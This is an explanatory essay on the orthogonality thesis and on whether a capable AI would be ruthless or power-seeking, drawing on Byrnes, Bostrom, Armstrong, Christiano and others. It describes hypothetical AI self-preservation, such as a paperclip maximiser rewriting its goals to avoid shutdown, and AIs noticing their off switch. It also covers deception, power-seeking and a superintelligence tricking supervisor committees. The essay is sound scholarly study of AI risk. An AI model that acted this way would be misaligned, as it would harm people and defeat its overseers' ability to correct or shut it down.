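# The orthogonality thesis, and whether a randomly chosen mind would be ruthless or power-seeking

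## The question and the ideas it rests on

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could care about human welfare, or only about the digits of pi. People who worry about AI use the thesis to warn that a very capable system might not share human values. But if intelligence doesn't determine a mind's goal, they also have to explain why a capable mind would be ruthless rather than kind.

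*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Steven Byrnes, February 2026) turns that question into a dialogue. Byrnes researches the safety of future AI that would learn roughly as brains do. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes tells a fictional optimist that, unless someone invents new safety techniques, such a system will be a ruthless sociopath, happy to lie, cheat and steal when that helps it and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. The optimist finds this a very specific and strange thing to expect, since neither people nor today's chatbots are like that.

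Byrnes agrees that it is strange. Almost no random thing is a ruthless sociopath, if only because a random thing is more likely to be something like a dirt clod, which has no intelligence. The optimist objects that the claim was about a random *mind*, and Byrnes asks how to pick one, since minds do not appear out of nowhere. The optimist then suggests using humans and large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The optimist argues that these are all the minds anyone has met, and that close to 100% of them are not ruthless sociopaths.

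Byrnes replies that "AI" covers systems with very little in common. A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, doesn't work like an LLM, and neither does MuZero, a program that taught itself board games and video games. The future system that worries Byrnes would have more in common with MuZero. Existing minds are therefore weak evidence about the next one, unless a similar process produces it. The optimist answers that Byrnes still needs a positive reason to expect ruthlessness and cannot simply declare it the default. Byrnes agrees, and the reason he gives concerns how engineers train AI, not how many possible minds are nasty.

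### Goals, intelligence and utility

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals and beliefs about the external world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. An LLM fits this description poorly on its own, but fits it better once engineers embed it in software that takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan, and revises it as results come in.

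A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. For a robot whose final goal is to deliver coffee, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, because it can't deliver coffee after being shut down. Most people, by contrast, also value staying alive for its own sake.

In this debate, intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not those ends are worthwhile. A burglar who plans well is intelligent in this sense, and so is an agent that devotes enormous ingenuity to counting grains of sand. Bostrom's claim is about this narrow skill. The objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless uses "intelligent" to mean something closer to "wise".

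A utility function expresses an agent's final goals as numbers, one for each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, theorists usually assume that it maximises *expected* utility. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to coffee, 0.6 to tea and 0 to no drink at all. It can have tea now, or give up the tea and walk to a café that has a 70% chance of being open and serving coffee:

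- Tea now: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- Walk to the café: (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

So the agent walks, but the arithmetic doesn't determine what it wants. The calculation would be the same if the outcome worth 1 were a stranger's recovery from an illness, or the stranger's death. Tarsney makes the general point that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. It is still a substantial assumption that an agent behaves this way, and Tarsney is sceptical of a popular argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must.

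### Rewards and examples

A reward function also assigns numbers, such as points in a game, to the states of an environment. In reinforcement learning, engineers let a system act, score what happens, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The system may still end up pursuing something other than what was scored. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

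Theorists also take a reward function as given and, without training anything, work out the best possible policy, or way of acting, under it. A theorem about that policy describes an ideal agent, and applying the theorem to a system produced by a messy training process requires a further argument.

Imitative learning uses examples instead of the scores used in reinforcement learning. Engineers train a system to predict what a person would do or write next, then have it do what it predicts. Pretraining, the stage in which an LLM learns from a huge body of text, works this way. A model that has learned to expect the letter "a" at some point in a sentence will write "a" there.

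Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the difference between learning from rewards and learning by imitation with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to it, and that nobody minds his standing there. This gives the observer no reason to queue unless it already likes ice cream. It can understand what Ahmed wants without caring whether he gets it. Byrnes expects an agent that learns from rewards to see people this way by default. An imitator, by contrast, learns to produce the behaviour it observes. Today's LLMs are first pretrained to imitate and then trained with reinforcement learning, and people disagree about which stage matters more for what the finished system is like.

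### Indifference, harm and power

The phrase "ruthless sociopath" combines two properties: not caring about others and being willing to harm them. Seeking power is a third property, though people discussing AI risk often treat it as if it followed from the first two. An agent can have any one of the three without the others.

An agent does not care about others if how they fare makes no difference to its final goals. Its utility function assigns the same value to two outcomes that differ only in how other people fare. Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only final goal is to calculate pi bears no one malice, but it would harm people if that yielded more digits, because nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. Suppose it had a second final goal, strong enough to override the first, of never acting on anything beyond its own computer. It would still care about nobody, but it would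 not hurt people to get more digits or try to gain control of anything else.

Conduct alone is a poor test of caring, because an indifferent agent will also behave kindly when it benefits from doing so. In the comments on his dialogue, Byrnes describes a case without that benefit. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter Beth in a house cut off by a blizzard, and nobody will ever know what she does. She could torture Beth out of curiosity, go and wash the dishes, or try to comfort her. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in Alice's position would choose comfort. The commenter arguing against him accepted that people do care about others for their own sake, but thought this motive weak compared with other incentives. The commenter's quick estimate from history was that somewhere between 10% and 90% of people have joined in practices showing callous disregard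 for life. That range is too wide to be a measurement, but it is some evidence against the optimist's "close to 100%".

Someone can be willing to harm others without being indifferent to everyone. A farmer who would burn down a rival's barn in a feud may still love his family and want no power beyond his own fields. Byrnes says that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath in the ordinary sense, but he grants that an AI with a similar character might still treat humans cruelly. So even if optimists are right that AIs will not be ruthless sociopaths, AIs may still be unsafe.

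Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and an agent seeks power when it chooses actions because they increase or preserve that ability. Thorstad gives an everyday example of power-seeking without ruthlessness. Money is useful for many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument that power is useful to almost everyone therefore does not establish what an agent would do to get it, which depends on the agent's other goals.

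### The argument in four links

The route from the orthogonality thesis to the prediction that a capable AI will seek power has four links:

1. Any goal is possible, however intelligent the agent.
2. Some probability distribution says how likely each goal is.
3. Most goals, weighted by that distribution, favour gaining power.
4. Training changes the distribution, making some goals more likely and others less.

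A short formula shows how they fit together. The probability that a system seeks power is a sum over all the goals it might have:

P(seeks power) = Σ P(goal) × P(seeks power, given that goal)

The probability that a randomly chosen mind seeks power is a sum over possible goals. Each term multiplies the probability that the mind has a given goal by the probability that an agent with that goal seeks power. Under the orthogonality thesis, we can't exclude a goal from this sum on the ground that no intelligent agent could have it. The thesis doesn't determine how probable each goal is, which depends on the distribution the mind is drawn from. Claims about the usefulness of power concern the second probability. Training changes the first, and may also change the second if it produces a system that doesn't choose its actions by looking for the best route to a goal.

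The chance that a system seeks power depends heavily on the distribution of goals, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 90% of agents with open-ended goals would seek power, but only 5% of agents with modest goals would. If open-ended goals have a probability of 80%, the chance that a system seeks power is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.05), or 73%. If training lowers the probability of open-ended goals to 10%, the chance falls to 13.5%. Two people could disagree about which estimate is right while agreeing completely about orthogonality and about how useful power is. Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe. Tarsney notes that the argument needs further premises for that, including that an AI with superhuman abilities that values power would endanger humanity.

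Only a few critics dispute that strange goals are possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the standard scare story, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips, highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In evolved creatures the two develop together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument concerns where minds come from, and it seems to count more against treating every goal as equally likely than against the claim that any goal is possible.

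The optimist objection concerns the distribution of possible minds. An early version appeared on the economics site Econlib (2016), in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Yudkowsky had argued that AI is a critical problem partly because it is "not automatically nice". The reply called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, including humans. Yudkowsky's conclusion needed the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which the reply found plausible. The complaint was that he had argued from a mere possibility when he needed a probability. Byrnes raises the same problem from the pessimists' side when he asks how to pick a random mind.

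Thorstad challenges the claim that most goals favour power. He argues that leading arguments fail to show that agents will pursue power, let alone pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future, though he does not deny that power is useful. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim, but he also finds that in many situations, ranking an agent's options by how much power they offer requires knowing something about its final goals. This limits how much the claim can predict.

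People who take AI risk seriously disagree about the effect of training. In his dialogue, Byrnes describes two groups, though he admits the description is a caricature. The larger group puts the probability of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50% and does not expect superintelligence to be ruthless by default. The smaller group, which includes Byrnes, does expect this and considers a 50% chance of survival wildly over-optimistic. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) places Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in the pessimistic camp and almost everyone who works on LLMs in the other. He writes that people in the LLM camp who fear AI will scheme against its makers often expect the cause to be haste, carelessness or bad actors. He changed "probably" to "often" after a commenter objected that most people with serious worries expect such scheming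 to emerge naturally.

People who expect training to help point mainly to imitation. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputes the picture of an AI bent on one narrow goal. He writes that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining (quoted in the LessWrong post *On the adolescence of technology*). Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

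Byrnes accepts a good deal of this. He thinks current LLMs are mostly not ruthless because they imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless either. But unlike the optimists, he thinks imitation can never produce superintelligence. He thinks the methods that could, reinforcement learning and planning towards an objective, will produce ruthless AIs unless someone finds a way to prevent it. His pessimism therefore does not depend on whether most possible minds are ruthless.

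## What the orthogonality thesis claims and the arguments for it

The orthogonality thesis began as an answer to the hopeful idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. A commenter on *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, an essay that restates the classic arguments about AI risk for machine learning, remembers meeting otherwise thoughtful people who believed this. Another recalls that Yudkowsky once believed it too, and saw little need for research on giving AI good goals because he thought that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them. Showing that one highly intelligent mind without moral motives could exist is enough to refute this idea, but far from enough to predict what future AIs will want.

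### Bostrom's formulation and its exceptions

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Each point on a graph with these axes pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal, and Bostrom claims that, with a few exceptions, an agent with that pairing is logically possible. He adds in a footnote that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it hard in practice to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

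Bostrom thinks people find this surprising because they have met so few kinds of mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An intelligent alien would be stranger than either, but it would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these things.

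Bostrom's exceptions are narrow. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a very complex goal. An agent also has to use its goal in making decisions, so a sentence about justice in a file that its planning software never opens is not one of its goals. Using a goal takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. These limits on memory and processing mostly affect simple systems, so they offer little reassurance about superintelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid could exist at a given moment, but it may not stay intelligent for long.

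Armstrong is blunter in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and defends the thesis, but writes that "taken literally" it is false. Some goals are mathematically incompatible with becoming more intelligent. Any consistent system of formal reasoning that includes arithmetic has a true statement, called its Gödel statement, that the system can't prove. If an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become, becoming that being would prevent it from achieving its goal. Armstrong therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also sets aside goals too complex for any agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

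Another exception is agents that change their own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes real weight, and ends up with more paperclips than if they had switched it off. Whether an agent sees the advantage of doing this depends on its intelligence, so here intelligence affects goals. But the paper accepts that the full thesis applies to an AI with no serious rivals, so its examples count only against the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible in *every* environment.

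### Search, desire and reason

Bostrom's main argument for the thesis is that an agent can search for plans whatever its goal is. Some game-playing programs, for example, explore possible sequences of moves and score the outcomes, and *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* points out that if a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search becomes very good at finding ways to lose.

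Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly that its ability to serve many ends is unsurprising. The more substantial assumption is that skill at planning can be general, so that an agent good at curing diseases could be just as good at spreading them if it wanted to.

A critic could grant this and still say that intelligence brings true beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs bring motives. Bostrom responds with the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, which holds that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes the house is on fire will run only if they want to live, or want something else that running would achieve. Similarly, a superintelligence with no desire to avoid wrongdoing could conclude that killing people is wrong and go on doing it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom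 on Hume's side against the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the ability to reason about means might also bring moral insight.

Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, and Bostrom doesn't want to depend on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves:

- **A stronger desire could win.** An AI might feel some pull from the belief that it should spare a forest, but want paperclips more.
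- **The agent might never form the motivating beliefs.** It could be superb at prediction and planning without ever arriving at them.
- **The agent might have no beliefs or desires in the human sense.** If engineers could build a powerful planning system with nothing that plays the role of either, a theory of how human beliefs motivate people would not apply to it.

The possibility of a stronger desire is the most convincing of these, because people often do things they believe to be wrong. The system without beliefs or desires is more speculative, since Bostrom says only that the thesis would still hold if such a system could be built for any goal. Bostrom's argument needs only the possibility of such cases, so all three support it, but they don't show how often a real AI would understand morality and ignore it.

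Another objection is that some goals are too irrational for an intelligent being to have. Bostrom discusses a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would, but this never affects his plans. Parfit calls this pattern Future-Tuesday-Indifference and considers it irrational.

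Bostrom's argument requires only that the man could be extremely good at getting what he wants, so Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right. The man could compare surgeons, predict how much each operation would hurt, and schedule the most painful one for a Tuesday. Bostrom therefore states his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality, which some philosophers take to include having reasonable ends. He makes the same argument about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be an excellent planner and still lack what it takes to understand them fully.

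The narrow concept is the useful one for predicting what an AI will do, because an unreasonable agent can still be powerful. But it also limits what Bostrom has shown, because planning ability and moral understanding could be separate in principle and still tend to develop together. Some moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, expect this. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a vastly superhuman mind would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and gives the thesis only about a 50% chance of being true.

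### From ideal agents to ones people could build

Bostrom's arguments are mostly about which agents are conceivable. Armstrong argues in three steps from conceivable agents to machines that people could build.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its environment and maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Any goal whose achievement can be measured could supply the signal, and AIXI would pursue each equally well. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines a being with similar powers trying to design the best agent for its goal that could exist in our universe. The result would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with that goal. Someone who thinks no such agent is possible has to say that this designer would fail, and that a rich and determined human society would also fail, even with a million years to work on the problem.

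This step assumes that success at the goal is measurable, and that the limits of real computers don't rule out some goals while allowing others. It also gives little attention to the difference between wanting a reward signal and wanting something in the world. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page that Yudkowsky edited, notes that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in theory run, can care only about its own sensory data. It could seek a signal that reports diamonds, but the design would be hard to adapt so that it cared about the diamonds themselves. AIXI is therefore better evidence about agents that seek rewards than about agents with goals in the outside world.

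The next step concerns AI at about the human level and assumes that people can build it. If the AI has an explicit utility function that programmers can replace, they can give it any goal they can write down. Neural networks and many other designs have no such replaceable part, so for these Armstrong argues from the variety of human beings. There have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who enjoyed public executions. He reasons that people who can build human-level AI could build one with any goal that a person has ever had. The clearest case is a digital copy of that person's brain.

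To extend the argument to stranger goals, he points out that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. An AI could have the same structure, with one component whose only goal is to survive and a second that deletes the first if it stops making progress towards the chosen goal. The second component needn't be clever, but it must be able to measure progress. Measuring whether people are flourishing is much harder than counting paperclips, so the method works least well for some of the goals designers would most like to use.

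Armstrong considers the final step, to superhuman AI, the most vulnerable. The process used to create a superintelligence, perhaps letting an AI repeatedly improve itself, might not be able to produce every goal. Armstrong distinguishes two versions of this worry. *Incompleteness* means that large categories of goals are out of reach. *Convergence* means that every superintelligence of human design would end up with one of a small set of goals, even if its makers knew about the problem and tried to prevent it.

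Most of Armstrong's arguments are against convergence. If people could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. This assumes that an Oracle is possible and that its answers can be trusted, whatever its own goals are. Armstrong also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence, but he admits that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any possible committee.

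These arguments make it hard to believe that *every* superintelligence must converge on the same few goals. They are weaker against incompleteness, as Armstrong acknowledges, and he does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. They are also compatible with a strong tendency toward similar goals, since Armstrong's conclusion would still be true if 95% of superintelligences came to share them.

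### Four claims under one name

When people discuss orthogonality, they may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Agents with almost any combination of intelligence and final goal are possible.
2. An agent with a strange goal need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires.
3. Among the AIs that will actually exist, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.
4. The AIs that will actually exist are likely to have bad goals.

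Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly for the possibility of such agents. Yudkowsky's Arbital page calls the claim about efficiency the strong form of the thesis. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat so that we could keep working. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we could, without needing a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless. The claim covers only goals that an agent could feasibly work towards, which excludes goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

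One argument for the strong form is that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't need curiosity to be a good scientist, because it would understand that science leads to more paperclips. Another is based on the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want the murders that would follow. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to make itself kinder. This matters because the strong form would be false if only agents with humane goals could keep their goals as they became more intelligent.

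A weaker argument for the thesis is that there are so many possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, then there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and each is a chance for the statement "some mind has this property" to be true. But as Arbital acknowledges, that would be just as good a reason to expect a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter on the page compares the argument to concluding that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many numbers, though none of the infinitely many whole numbers does.

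The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) objected to how confident people were in the strong form. Yudkowsky had proposed a test: a paperclip maximiser should be able to reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% confidence in this was far too high. He thought it would still be too high if the threshold were only 50%, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". The only robust argument he could see concerned agents with unlimited computing power, and it left open how efficient a real agent would be. He also thought that if orthogonality did fail, the result would probably be bad for people, because human values were much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that agents couldn't pursue efficiently. Efficient systems might be able to pursue only something like an internal reward signal.

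But a small loss of efficiency need not be disastrous. In Christiano's rough model of two projects racing to take over the world, being 5% less productive lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%.

Whether intelligence and goals are correlated among real AIs is a separate question. Suppose there are 1,000 moderately intelligent AIs, of which 500 are kind, and 1,000 extremely intelligent ones, of which 990 are kind. All four combinations exist, but the more intelligent AIs are much more likely to be kind, so the possibility of brilliant, unkind AIs doesn't rule out a correlation. Now suppose that 990 in each group are kind. Intelligence and kindness are then uncorrelated, but almost every AI is kind. A lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that bad goals are likely.

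To apply the thesis to real AI systems, people often assume that making a system capable and giving it goals are independent processes. Ben Garfinkel, as quoted in *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, calls this the *process orthogonality thesis*. It is true of the simple game-playing search whose scores a programmer can reverse. It is less true of the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on many chess-specific rules of thumb. It is even less plausible for typical machine learning, in which the same data and scoring shape both a system's abilities and its goals. For example, a very simple training task will never produce complex skills. The essay allows that the assumption might be mostly true of a model that gets most of its abilities from pretraining and most of its goals from later training.

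The four claims are easy to confuse, and the name adds to the confusion because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals an agent could have. This could mean that intelligence rules out very few goals, or that knowing how intelligent an AI is tells us almost nothing about what it wants. His arguments support only the first reading. The Econlib reply to Yudkowsky objected to a similar shift, from saying that dangerous AI is possible to saying that it is likely.

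*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay critical of the thesis, accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser could exist but disputes that its goal would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification.

### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis gives no probability for any goal. Tarsney treats the difficulty of giving an AI the right values as a separate premise in the argument for catastrophic risk, because orthogonality implies only that intelligence doesn't guarantee them. Bostrom says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. If he is right, that is a reason to worry, but it is a claim about engineering that doesn't follow from the thesis.

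Armstrong writes that, in practice, a particular team will make the first advanced AIs with particular methods and aims, and its methods will probably focus on a small part of the range of possible goals. He sees the thesis mainly as a warning to that team that intelligence alone will not produce good goals, so the team has to work on the goals directly.

Bostrom also thinks people can predict what a superintelligent agent will want. Some predictions can come from the instrumental goals that many final goals share, and others from the agent's design. If its designers can give it a stable goal of their choosing, then knowing who they are and what they want is a good guide to what it will do. Greater intelligence would make it better at pursuing that goal.

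An AI might also inherit its goals from a person. Bostrom's example is a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might keep some of the person's motives even after engineers had made it far more intelligent. He warns that copying or enhancing the brain could easily corrupt those motives. But if they survived, the person's character would be a much better guide to what the AI wanted than the range of possible minds.

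## Objections that intelligence shapes goals

Bostrom treats intelligence as a skill that would serve any goal equally well. But people who learn more and think harder often come to want different things, and several philosophers expect the same of an AI. Some of them think a superintelligence would become moral, while others think only that its goals would drift from the ones its designers chose.

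### Would a superintelligence discover morality and act on it?

The essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* relies on moral realism. Its argument has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
3. Discovering them would make it want to act on them, strongly enough to override any goal that conflicted with them.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent being would act morally whatever it wanted at the start.

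The essay gives moral realism a probability of about 85%. It supports the second premise by noting that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics. Realists of this kind think moral truths are abstract in much the same way as mathematical ones, so a mind that could discover mathematical truths should be able to discover moral truths too.

The third premise is needed because, as Bostrom pointed out, an agent might know a moral truth without caring about it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the full set of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it.

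Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some reason or motive to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27% of these philosophers would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, in which other motives can outweigh the moral one or only psychologically normal people have it.

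Even strong internalism doesn't rescue the argument. Suppose an AI writes excellent papers on ethics, says that killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would say that it never *sincerely* judged killing to be wrong, because a sincere judgement would have motivated it. Dung points out that this doesn't help the people it kills. "Discover" has two possible meanings here. If discovering a moral truth includes caring about it, intelligence may not be enough to discover it; otherwise, the AI can discover the truth and ignore it.

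Defenders of the argument also appeal to human history. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about AI, because those scientists also had ordinary human feelings, and some, such as Einstein, were Jewish and had strong personal reasons to oppose the regime. Intelligent psychopaths are evidence against the argument. The essay replies that a fully rational AI, unlike humans, would not suffer from weakness of will, but this assumes that being fully rational includes having moral aims, which is the point in dispute.

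The usual defence of orthogonality, that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to change its goal, has a similar weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an AI couldn't broaden its outlook and see that another goal was better. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, and the realist argument implies that they are not.

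Even a moral superintelligence might not spare humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. An AI that followed this morality would have reason to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure.

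If the three premises hold for every possible mind, even the modest claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist is false. If they hold only for most minds, such agents are possible but rare.

### Learning a goal from the people who set it

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without starting from objective moral facts. He begins with the difficulty of stating a goal such as "maximise paperclips" in full. Do staples count? Does a paperclip 20 nanometres long count, when it could never hold paper? Do the objects still count once the AI has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it? His argument goes roughly like this:

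1. Programmers can't specify a complex goal in full, so a superintelligence has to learn what its goal is.
2. It will do this by looking for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
3. A good fit has to take in the goals of its successors and predecessors, including the humans who designed it.
4. Fitting everyone's goals together in this way is ethical reasoning, or something close to it.

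So a superintelligence with a complex goal would probably be ethical.

Petersen defends the third premise by noting that software can copy and rewrite itself, so he thinks an AI would see no sharp line between its own future self and a separate descendant with the same goal. He then applies the same reasoning to the AI's origins. The AI would see that its designers had given it a goal, ask why they wanted paperclips, and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on the boss of an office supply store, the AI would notice that her goals also had a history involving other people, and would find no clear boundary between her goals and everyone else's.

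Extending the chain backwards is the doubtful part. An agent has a reason to care about its successors because they will carry on its work, but it has no such reason to care about its predecessors' wishes unless it already wants to fulfil them. A woman can understand exactly why her parents sent her to law school and still become a painter. Coherence alone doesn't give an agent a motive to do what its predecessors intended. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of the Roman emperor Caligula as a perfectly consistent agent who aims to maximise suffering.

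Petersen is more convincing about goals that set an agent against itself. Bostrom had argued that Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could still be an excellent planner. Petersen borrows a reply from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense with the same indifference. Hortense saves money on anaesthetic by booking painful surgery for a Tuesday. But she knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. This is hard to call excellent planning. Street also imagines someone who stays calm about pain even when Tuesday comes, and Petersen accepts that this person's goals are coherent. Coherence therefore counts against plans that defeat one another, but not against strange goals in general.

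Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He allows that his argument might not apply to a very simple goal, such as maximising the number of objects of a particular alloy, shape and size, because an AI might not need to learn anything about its designers to pursue it. If his argument works, it shows that among the AIs that people actually build, the more intelligent ones will tend to have better goals, but it doesn't rule out intelligent agents with terrible goals.

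### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that planning skill can go with any goal. They deny that this helps to show that AI could cause human extinction. They take the standard argument to be:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
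3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

In their view, the argument fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that humans would lose control is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the claim about goals is only about *instrumental* intelligence, or planning skill.

Müller and Cannon say the argument also fails if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. A generally intelligent AI could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so its intelligence couldn't be combined with just any goal. An AI with only instrumental intelligence would not be dangerous enough for the argument to work. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, plays far better than any human but has no information about the world outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game,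 such as its power supply and its off switch. People do this all the time, for instance when an adult playing chess with a child decides to let the child win. Müller and Cannon think defenders of the argument are being arbitrary when they assume that an AI could realise it won't win if someone turns it off, but could never realise that some things are more important than winning.

Häggström replies that the AI could consider both thoughts, but would accept only what it found to be true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the AI wants only to win at Go and judges importance by that goal, the thought that something is more important than winning is false, and a more intelligent AI would be better at seeing that.

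This reply shows that the line isn't arbitrary. An AI needs a broader picture of the world to notice its off switch, but that picture doesn't provide a competing value, which the AI would need to decide that winning isn't worth the trouble. A system that could predict how engineers, banks and power stations would react to its actions might be very dangerous without doubting its goal. Dung adds that an AI might not need to be superintelligent to overpower humanity if it surpassed people in a few strategically important areas.

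Müller and Cannon can still point out that humans, the only clear examples of general intelligence, do revise their goals. Häggström thinks people do this partly because they have no clear idea what their final goals are. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up. This is more plausible for oxygen than for food, since hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause. The human example is some evidence that general intelligence and changing goals go together, but people's goals don't always change for the better.

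Müller and Cannon concede that an AI with great planning skill could do enormous, perhaps catastrophic, damage. Their objection does not challenge Bostrom's claim about possible agents, because Bostrom was talking about planning skill. They dispute what follows from that claim, but the argument for risk still holds if planning skill is enough to make an AI dangerous.

### When an agent's concepts turn out to be confused

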